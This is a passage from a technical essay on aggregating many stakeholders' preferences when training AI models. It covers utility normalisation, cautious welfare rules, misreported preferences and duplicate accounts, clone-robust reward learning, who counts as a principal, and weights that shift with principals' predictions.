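which is 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. More comparisons per user could in principle reveal the minority, but the bound still applies to every rule that rarely picks a response which loses to all the others. The table compares the usual method, which fits one reward to everybody's choices, with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons.

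| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for the rules above | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| One fitted reward | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case arises when nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c that the starting model almost never produces. The fitted rewards of a and b then depend on how often each beats c. A tiny minority that loves b can raise b's reward above a's, even though a gives the population far more utility. The new policy must stay near the starting model, so it cannot switch to c and chooses b instead. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare.

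These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in real populations. But assuming that everyone has the same β makes the developer's task easier, because it provides comparable units. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that the loss also occurs outside contrived populations. Where ordinary training converges, the effects on total welfare of giving each training source slightly more influence average to 0, but the individual effects generally don't equal 0. At the true optimum each of them would, so reweighting the sources could usually still raise welfare.

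The missing levels cause a worse problem for maximin, and neither a low β nor more data helps. Suppose A gets 0.1 from x and 0 from y, while B gets 0.9 from x and 1 from y. Maximin chooses x. If instead A gets 1 from x and 0.9 from y, while B gets 0 and 0.1, maximin chooses y. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from comparisons, because each person's utility difference between x and y is the same in both. Whichever option she picks, in one of the cases somebody gets 0 when everyone could have had at least 0.1. Tossing a coin guarantees everyone an expected utility of at least 0.05, half of what was possible. With n people who each slightly prefer a different option, she cannot guarantee more than 1/n of what was possible.

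### Asking how much people care

A developer could get better evidence of preference strength from how long annotators take to answer, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. On simulated data, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 61 to 83 per cent of the comparisons. Because some people are quicker than others in general, it compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It can therefore help a developer learn each person's own scale, but it can't compare one person's scale with another's.

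Money seems to offer a common unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) start from the problem that choice frequencies don't measure how strongly even a single person prefers one response to another. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that relies only on such choices can always find the most preferred model.

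Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This is good evidence that people can report how strong their preferences are. However, the paper treats labellers as sources of information about a single set of preferences, the developer's. If the labellers were stakeholders, a student with little money would offer less than a parent with a good salary, and the rule would give the student less weight. The amounts also measure only differences, so they can't show who is worse off.

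### Best and worst outcomes

0–1 normalisation removes the quantities that the data don't determine. If the developer normalises each person's average reward over policies, βᵢ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, and the constants cancel because every policy faces the same prompts. The result no longer depends on how noisy the person's answers were overall, but the learned reward must still be right about the relative strength of their preferences.

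The normalisation replaces the missing units and levels with a convention. For units, the convention is Karni and Weymark's judgment that a move from worst to best outcome counts the same for everyone. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) restates this judgment in terms of small changes in probability. A cautious rule also requires everyone to be equally badly off at 0, which does not follow from that judgment. For example, the student's worst outcome may be an evening of homework, while the teacher's may be a ruined course.

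The convention also depends on which outcomes count as feasible. Suppose the homework assistant could publish next month's exam paper, which the teacher values at −99 on her original scale. The student and the parent place this outcome between their best and worst. For the teacher, refusal is still worth 1, but the full solution rises from 0 to

(0 + 99)/(1 + 99) = 0.99

and hints rise from 0.5 to 0.995. If only the student and the teacher count, maximin used to choose hints, which gave the worse-off person 0.4. Now it chooses the full solution, which scores 0.99. The teacher's objection has almost disappeared because something much worse could happen to her, even though nobody intends to let it happen. Independence of inessential expansion does not prevent this, because the leak is a new worst outcome for her.

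A new best outcome has the opposite effect on levels. If the student could imagine a response worth 100 to him, his utility from the full solution would fall from 1 to 0.01. He would look very badly off under every ordinary option, so a cautious rule would give him a high weight.

For a language model, the best and worst outcomes are hard to find in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. The developer could search for the response with the highest learned reward, but a thorough search tends to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. She also has to decide whether dangerous responses that the language model has learned not to give still count as feasible.

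If she samples responses instead, the range depends on how many she draws. Suppose two people's rewards have the same standard deviation, but A's follow a normal distribution and B's a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. In a sample of 10 responses, the expected gap between the highest and lowest reward is 3.1 standard deviations for A and 3.2 for B. With 1,000 responses, it is 6.5 for A and 9.6 for B. B's preferences between typical responses then count about a third less than A's, only because she drew more responses. If both gaps doubled, all the utility differences would halve, which is equivalent to doubling θ.

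She could normalise over whole policies by training two models for each person, one to please them as much as possible and one to please them as little as possible. That avoids searching for single responses, but the range still depends on how well the training works, and few developers would want to train a model solely to displease someone.

### Why context might matter

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend this dependence on other outcomes. Arrow's theorem rules it out by requiring that the ranking of a menu of options not depend on people's preferences about anything outside the menu, and that removing options not change how the rest compare. Peitler and Schlag argue that both conditions discard relevant information.

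Their example against the first condition, taken from David Pearce, involves five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. If only x and y are considered, normalisation gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. If outcomes in which each of the other children dies are also included, losing one toy lowers a child's utility only trivially, perhaps from 1 to 0.999, and y wins by 4.996 to 4. The wider set of outcomes also changes the result under maximin. With only x and y, each option gives somebody 0, so the two tie. In the wider set, the lowest utility is 0.999 under y and 0 under x, so maximin selects y.

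They use an example from Sen to argue against the second condition. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. Fairness may likewise depend on what other options are available.

Peitler and Schlag prove that slightly relaxing the first condition leads to a form of relative utilitarianism that normalises utilities over every outcome possible in the setting, whether or not it is available now. Slightly relaxing the second leads to a form that normalises over the current menu. They illustrate the difference the choice of normalisation can make with a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if separate prices were banned.

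| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumer surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' utility, normalised over all possible prices | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' utility, normalised over all possible prices | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ban is better when measured in money. If the two groups are equally large, separate prices are better under normalisation over all possible prices, and the two policies tie under normalisation over just these two policies.

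They recommend the menu for bargaining, where people would never agree to some of the outside options, and the setting for public policy, where a series of decisions should be consistent. They also warn that a planner who can redefine the context for each decision can justify almost anything. Training an assistant resembles policymaking in this respect. If the developer normalised separately for each prompt, a preference about a comma would span the same range as a preference about medical advice. The developer should choose one set of possible policies, write it down before seeing any scores, and use it for all later decisions.

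People who are indifferent between all the options need separate treatment. Peitler and Schlag assign such a person 0 for every option, which does not affect the ranking when utilities are summed but would make every option score 0 under maximin. The multiplier rule avoids this because indifferent people do not affect its choices. Kurata and Nakamura assume that nobody is completely indifferent, but near-indifference is also a problem, because normalisation stretches a barely noticeable preference, along with any errors in measuring it, to the full range from 0 to 1.

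### Other normalisations

Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation makes the unit depend less on extremes than 0–1 normalisation does. Whitfill and Slocum do this to the amounts each labeller would pay. Suppose the teacher's utility is usually 1 or 0, equally often, but one sampled response in 10,000 leaks the exam and gives her −99. Including the leak raises her standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.1. The difference between her two usual utilities then falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.9, whereas under 0–1 normalisation it falls from 1 to 0.01.

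This seems a better unit for a language model, because the developer can estimate it from a moderate sample. It still depends on which prompts and responses she samples, and it does not provide levels. Setting each person's mean to 0 assumes that everyone is equally well off on average, which would hide a group that the assistant serves badly on nearly every prompt.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, for utilities that are linear in a few objectives. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a heart allocation system. The six objectives included years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. An algorithm estimated how important each objective was to each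 person from about 40 comparisons. The answers determine only the proportions between a person's importance scores, because doubling all the scores would not change any answer. The researchers therefore scaled each person's scores so that their squares summed to 1, and then averaged them across people. They note that any such average requires a common normalisation, and that one could instead make the scores themselves sum to 1.

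The choice between the two can matter a great deal, because scaling by squares gives more influence to people who care about many things. For example, one respondent might care only about years of life and another equally about all six objectives. If each person's scores sum to 1, the average gives years of life 58 per cent of the total importance. If the squares of each person's scores sum to 1 instead, the second respondent's scores rise from 0.17 to 0.41 each, and the share of years of life drops to 41 per cent.

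Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the averaged scores. In simulations, it achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for current US policy. The case for the new policy depends much less on the normalisation than those percentages do. The new policy did better than the current one on five of the six objectives, though only slightly on some, and worse on distance (731 miles per heart against 610), so any normalisation that gave distance a low importance would have favoured it. A developer can likewise check whether the choice among her own options depends on the units, and worry about them only if it does.

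### Misreported utilities

Rawat lists exaggeration of the kind in Park and colleagues' example among the social-choice problems for human feedback. 0–1 normalisation makes the crudest exaggeration pointless, because the student's normalised utilities stay the same if he multiplies all his utilities by ten or claims to be 5 points worse off under every option. It also removes the advantage an annotator would gain by answering with unnatural consistency to make a learned reward look stronger.

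Normalisation does not stop people from falsely claiming to be badly off under a particular option. A prefers P, which gives her 0.9, to Q, which gives her 0.6. At θ = 0.25, the developer would choose Q by 0.582 to 0.439. If A claims that Q gives her only 0.1, Q's score falls to 0.309 and P wins. Any claim below about 0.29 would be enough. The lie cannot be detected from the normalisation, because her best and worst outcomes are still at 1 and 0. The lie lowers Q's score by 0.273, compared with 0.167 under equal fixed weights, because it also makes A look like the worst-off person and so raises her weight.

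A can also pretend to want a policy that she will not get. Suppose she claims that another feasible policy would be twice as good for her as her real favourite. Her normalised utilities halve, to 0.45 under P and 0.3 under Q. In a plain weighted sum, this would halve her influence on the choice between P and Q. Under the multiplier rule at θ = 0.25, the difference between her two exponential terms rises from 0.063 to 0.136, so her influence more than doubles. The claim helps her because she was well off and had little weight to begin with.

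Charging people for their claims, as Park and colleagues suggest, would favour those with more money. Checking claims against behaviour also helps, for instance by seeing whether the teacher stops using an assistant she describes as useless. Neither measure deals with someone who reports several times through fake accounts. The developer can also reduce the reward for lying by raising θ. A claim to be 0.3 worse off multiplies a person's weight relative to everyone else's by 3.3 at θ = 0.25, but only by 1.35 at θ = 1. If the developer cannot verify people's claims, she should set θ higher than her doubts about the weights alone would justify.

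## A changing set of principals

Kurata and Nakamura's axioms do not relate problems that involve different people, so the penalty for three stakeholders does not constrain the penalty for four. No developer can keep the list of stakeholders fixed for long, because students enrol and leave, a parent registers twice, or a second school signs up. Each time, she has to write a new penalty, and some natural ways of writing it change choices that should stay the same.

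### Duplicate accounts

Suppose C opens a second account. The developer doesn't know that both accounts belong to C, so she resets the reference weights to 1/4 each. At θ = 4 her choice switches from P to Q:

| Accounts | Reference weights | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 each | 0.621 | 0.583 | P |
| A, B and two for C | 1/4 each | 0.512 | 0.575 | Q |
| A, B and two for C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.621 | 0.583 | P |

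If she divides C's original weight between the two accounts, nothing changes. The multiplier rule adds up qᵢ·exp(−Uᵢ/θ), and two terms with half the weight each add up to one term with the full weight.

Other penalties can fail even when the accounts share C's weight. If the penalty is twice the squared distance from the reference weights, she picks P by 0.598 to 0.583 when C has one account, but Q by 0.583 to 0.580 when C has two accounts at 1/6 each. Raising C's total weight by d adds 2d² to the penalty with one account but only d² with two, because each account's weight then moves by d/2. Dividing each squared difference by its reference weight, as in the quadratic penalty that leads to the mean-variance formula, removes the problem.

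Adding a copy of C doesn't change what maximin chooses, because the second C is no worse off than the first. Guaranteeing every account a weight of at least 0.2 is a poor substitute, because five accounts must each get exactly 0.2, which reduces the rule to a fixed weighted sum, and a sixth makes the guarantee impossible.

Under the multiplier rule with equal weights per account, a second account has the same effect on choices as lowering its owner's utility by θ log 2 under every option. This reduction is 2.77 at θ = 4, more than the whole 0–1 scale, but only 0.17 at θ = 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the developer prefers Q, and A would need five accounts to get P. A high θ protects the developer against misreported utilities but makes fake accounts more effective, so she can't defend against both with one parameter.

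The better defence is to find out which accounts belong to the same person. Anonymity, the axiom that swapping two people's preferences changes nothing, does not help, because applying it to accounts requires equal reference weights for all four, which C exploits.

### Copies of answers

Preference-learning researchers have studied a related problem in which the duplicates are answers. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change who wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard way of fitting a reward model lacks an approximate version of this property, because its rewards follow average win rates.

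Suppose 60 per cent of annotators think like the teacher in the homework example, 30 per cent like the student and 10 per cent like the parent. Refusal wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with either alternative, while hints win 70 per cent against the full solution and 40 per cent against refusal. With one response of each kind, refusal scores 0.6 and hints 0.55. If the data contain three wordings of the full solution, hints score (3 × 0.7 + 0.4)/4, or 0.625, and overtake refusal even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

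As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Three near-identical wordings then together get roughly the weight of one. In a small test with language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard rewards much more than the reweighted ones. The guarantee depends on a measure of distance, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

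Applying the same remedy to people would be a mistake, because a second student who wants worked solutions is another person with a claim, while a second wording of an answer adds almost no information. If 29 students in a class want worked solutions and one wants hints, weighting by similarity could give the one student as much say as the other 29 together. Similar preferences may justify checking for fake accounts, but they are not enough evidence to merge the accounts.

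### Newcomers and departures

When D joins, the simplest policy is to give D a reference weight ε and multiply everyone else's by 1 − ε. Under the multiplier rule, the new score W′ then depends only on the old score W and D's utility:

W′(f) = −θ log[(1 − ε)·exp(−W(f)/θ) + ε·exp(−U_D(f)/θ)]

The developer can keep only each option's score and discard the individual utilities used to compute it. Suppose D joins with a reference weight of 1/4 and a utility of 0.5 under both policies. At θ = 4, P's score falls from 0.621 to 0.591 and Q's from 0.583 to 0.562. Because D is indifferent between the policies, adding D can't change their ranking, whatever utility D assigns to both.

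Her choice can change if she takes D's weight from one person. At θ = 0.25 she prefers Q, but she switches to P if D's weight of 1/4 comes entirely out of C's 1/3, leaving C with 1/12. This happens even though D doesn't care which policy she picks.

Kurata and Nakamura's name for this condition is separability: indifferent people should not influence the ranking. Most penalties, including the squared one, violate it. With twice the squared distance from equal weights, A, B and C prefer P. Add D, reset the weights to 1/4 each, and the result depends on how well off D is:

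| D's utility under both policies | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.472 | 0.474 | Q |
| 1 | 0.677 | 0.671 | P |

Maximin handles copies well but does badly here. If D gets 0.1 under both policies, both score 0.1, so adding D turns a strong preference for Q (0.55 to 0.20) into a tie. Leximin, which Kurata and Nakamura derive partly from separability, would break the tie, but it isn't a variational rule.

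Among variational rules for three or more people in which everybody's gains always count, only the multiplier rule and fixed weighted sums are separable. By a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1960, a separable ranking can be written as a sum with one term per person. The equal-gain property then requires the terms to be exponential or linear. For a developer whose users come and go, this result seems to me a stronger argument for relative entropy than its convenience, though someone who cares how D compares with the others will not want separability.

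*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) lets the set of principals vary. It studies rules that produce a ranking of options for every finite group, and requires that if two separate groups both prefer f to g, the combined group does too. Given enough diversity of opinion, each person must have a weight that doesn't depend on who else is present. People may also be ranked, in which case only the highest-ranked members of a group count. If one group's strict preference must also prevail whenever the other group is indifferent, everybody has the same rank.

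Their theorem assumes that each group ranks options by a linear function, which rules out most variational rules. The multiplier rule still meets their condition on groups, because two groups' exponential sums add when the groups combine. The doubled squared penalty violates the condition. A, B and C together prefer P and D alone is indifferent, but with D at 0.2 the four of them prefer Q.

Departures are a problem when the policy causes them. Suppose C stops using the assistant under P, and the developer scores each policy only on its remaining users. At θ = 0.25, P scores 0.845 with A and B, while Q scores 0.582 with all three. She would choose P, which drove C away, even though the rule is supposed to protect C. A training loop that estimates utilities from current conversations can make this mistake without anyone noticing. To avoid it, she has to keep C on the list under both policies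 and estimate how well off C is without the assistant.

### Groups in place of people

Developers rarely have a separate reward for each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers usually cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their answers and fit one reward per cluster. Whoever chooses the clusters therefore also sets the weights.

Suppose 60 users have A's utilities, 30 have B's and 10 have C's. With three clusters and equal reference weights, the developer picks P at θ = 4, as before. If an analyst merges A's and B's users because they seem similar enough, the combined cluster has an average utility of 0.867 under P. With the two clusters weighted 1/2 each, the developer picks Q, which scores 0.575 to P's 0.519. The merge raises the weight of each C-type user from six times that of an A-type user to nine times. People often treat the number of clusters as a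 technical setting, without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

Setting each cluster's reference weight to its share of users removes most of this effect, and P then scores 0.795 with either grouping. The rest comes from inequality within clusters, which averaging hides. Under the multiplier rule, the developer can remove this too by recording each cluster's multiplier score instead of its average utility. The overall score is then the same however she draws the clusters, but she needs the individual utilities, which clustering was meant to let her do without.

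Halpern and colleagues also describe a method without clusters, which fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's. More than one set may fit, and a cautious rule's choice can depend on which one the developer finds. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of the responses x, y and z. In one case that fits these data, half of them rank the responses x–y–z and the other half z–y–x. In another, half rank them y–x–z and the other half z–x–y. If each first choice has a utility of 1, each second choice 0.5 and each last choice 0, maximin selects y in the first case and x in the second, although the comparison data are identical.

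### Who belongs on the list

The developer can use a high penalty to express that a large weight for the parent is unreasonable, but no penalty covers somebody who isn't on the list. The developer may wonder whether to include pupils at other schools who compete for the same university places, next year's students, or the AI system itself.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes principals from other people whose interests count. Principals are those whose instructions count and on whose behalf the model acts. The model takes no instructions from the others, such as third parties in a conversation. A single weight per person can't record this difference between giving instructions and having interests. The document also leaves open whether Claude itself has moral status.

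The developer could list every candidate and give the doubtful ones small reference weights. This works when there are few candidates, their preferences are known and θ is fairly high. At a low θ, small reference weights can become large ones, as in the example of the company that sold model answers. Small weights also add up across candidates. Suppose next year's students would get 1 from P and 0 from Q, and the developer gives them a reference weight of 1 per cent. At θ = 0.25 she still picks Q, by 0.560 to 0.442. If she lists ten future year groups with the same interests at 1 per cent each, she picks P, by 0.463 to 0.418, so her choice of policy depends on how finely she divides the future.

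AI systems make this worse, because anyone with enough hardware can run a thousand instances of a model. If each instance gets its own weight, a data centre operator can gain influence by running more instances. If all instances share one weight, the developer has assumed that a thousand copies matter no more than one, which is a contested moral claim. She also needs a utility function for every principal she includes, and an entity without interests has no preferences to normalise.

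A more careful approach is to put probabilities on whole lists. She calculates each policy's score once with D on the list and once without, then averages the two scores, weighted by the probability that D has standing. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that D counts as much as each of A, B and C, and D gets 1 from P and 0 from Q. With a mean reference weight of 0.075 for D and θ = 0.25, P scores higher on the single list, by 0.457 to 0.450, but Q scores higher when she averages over the two lists, by 0.492 to 0.458. D's marginal weight can't exceed 30 per cent when she averages, because D has no influence when D has no standing.

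The averaged score is still monotone and concave, and it still rises by t when everyone gains t, so it corresponds to some penalty on the longer list. In that sense φ can represent doubt about standing. But the developer must first think of D and supply the probabilities.

Some policies also change who will exist, so the rule has no common list of people on which to compare them. If she scores each policy using only the people who exist under it, adding a person whose utility is below the current score lowers the score, even if that person is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected. Average utilitarianism has the same well-known difficulty.

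### Authority instead of weight

Language-model developers mostly handle competing principals by ranking them by authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three types of principal and typically gives them trust in roughly this order: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on the model) and users. Operators can restrict what users may change, or give users more latitude, but never more than operators have themselves.

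The order isn't strict. Users have some entitlements that operators can't override, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust. The order also differs from the ranking in Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's theorem, where anyone below the top rank has no influence. In the homework example, the school is the operator and the student is the user. If the school has no view on whether explanations should include diagrams, the student's preference is followed.

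Unequal weights are a poor substitute for this. Suppose the school allows only hints. Following the school's rule gives the school a utility of 1 and the student 0, while breaking it gives them 0.7 and 1. A fixed weighted sum with weights of 0.92 and 0.08 favors following the school's rule, by 0.920 to 0.724. The multiplier rule with the same reference weights and θ = 0.25 favors breaking it, by 0.714 to 0.584, because it gives more weight to whoever is badly off, and obedience leaves the student badly off. Caution about weights therefore undermines authority when a principal has to accept an unwelcome decision, which is when authority is needed.

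Authority also varies with the subject. Anthropic wants the model to respect an operator's product decisions and a user's decisions about their own life, whereas a weight vector gives each person one weight that applies to every subject. Roles depend on someone's position in the conversation. A programmer testing her own product is both operator and user, so listing the roles as separate stakeholders would count her twice.

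A developer can combine the two approaches by using authority to determine which options are permissible and the variational rule to choose among them. The school's instruction removes full solutions, and the student's entitlements remove some other responses. The developer should fix the utility scales before removing any options, since otherwise each instruction would change people's best and worst outcomes. This combined approach seems closer to how organisations work than a single weighted sum. The parent can't give instructions, but their interests still count in the final choice.

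### Weights that follow predictions

Even when the list of principals is fixed and their authority is settled, the weights may have to change over time. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for principals who hold different beliefs and want an efficient policy. A policy is efficient if no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off, where each principal judges policies by their own beliefs.

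*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

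A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this plan. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, everything to Alice if it is above 2/3, and half to each in between, whatever the colour. To see what an efficient robot does, split the weighted sum of expected utilities by what the robot might observe:

Σᵢ wᵢ·Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σₒ Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(o)·Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o]

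Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to observation o, given the robot's earlier actions. After seeing o, the robot should maximise the inner sum, in which person i's weight is wᵢ·Pᵢ(o). With equal initial weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05, so giving her the whole cake is worth 13.5 and halving it is worth 10. The weights are updated as in Bayes' rule, but they measure influence. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

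The shift can be drastic. Suppose the student expects 80 per cent of pupils who use the assistant to pass an exam and the teacher expects 60 per cent. If 40 of the first 50 pass, the student's weight grows by a factor of 97 relative to the teacher's. If the two started with equal influence, the student now has about 99 per cent of it.

Every variational rule also favours the cake bet if the developer applies it to complete plans. On the 0–1 scale, the bet gives both people 0.9 and halving gives both 0.67, so the rule gives the plans those same scores. Suppose instead that she applies the rule afresh once the cake turns out to be red, and that the penalty is 0 at equal weights. Giving all the cake to Alice then scores at most 0.5, so the developer halves it. Both people could have foreseen this, and would then have expected only 0.67. As with the coin toss for the tutoring licence, the developer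 has to choose a plan once and keep to it.

This doesn't conflict with belief irrelevance, which concerns the penalty the developer uses when choosing the plan. Alice gains influence because her prediction came true, and the developer never judged Alice's beliefs in advance. But this does qualify the principle that a stakeholder's interests count the same however badly she predicts. Bob's interests are as important as before, but under the plan he bet his share of the cake on its colour.

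Whether he should be able to do so is a separate question. The bet is a clear case of Mongin's spurious unanimity, because both people like it only because each expects to win. It produces a total utility of 30 for certain, while halving produces 40. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own in response. They suggest that future systems should help principals share information before the theorem applies, and note that this kind of contract is useful only if the loser keeps honouring it.

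Two companies that jointly commission a system might meet those conditions and knowingly accept the risk, but the student and the teacher never agreed to stake their influence on exam results. In their case, the developer should use the results to correct the predictions without changing the weights.
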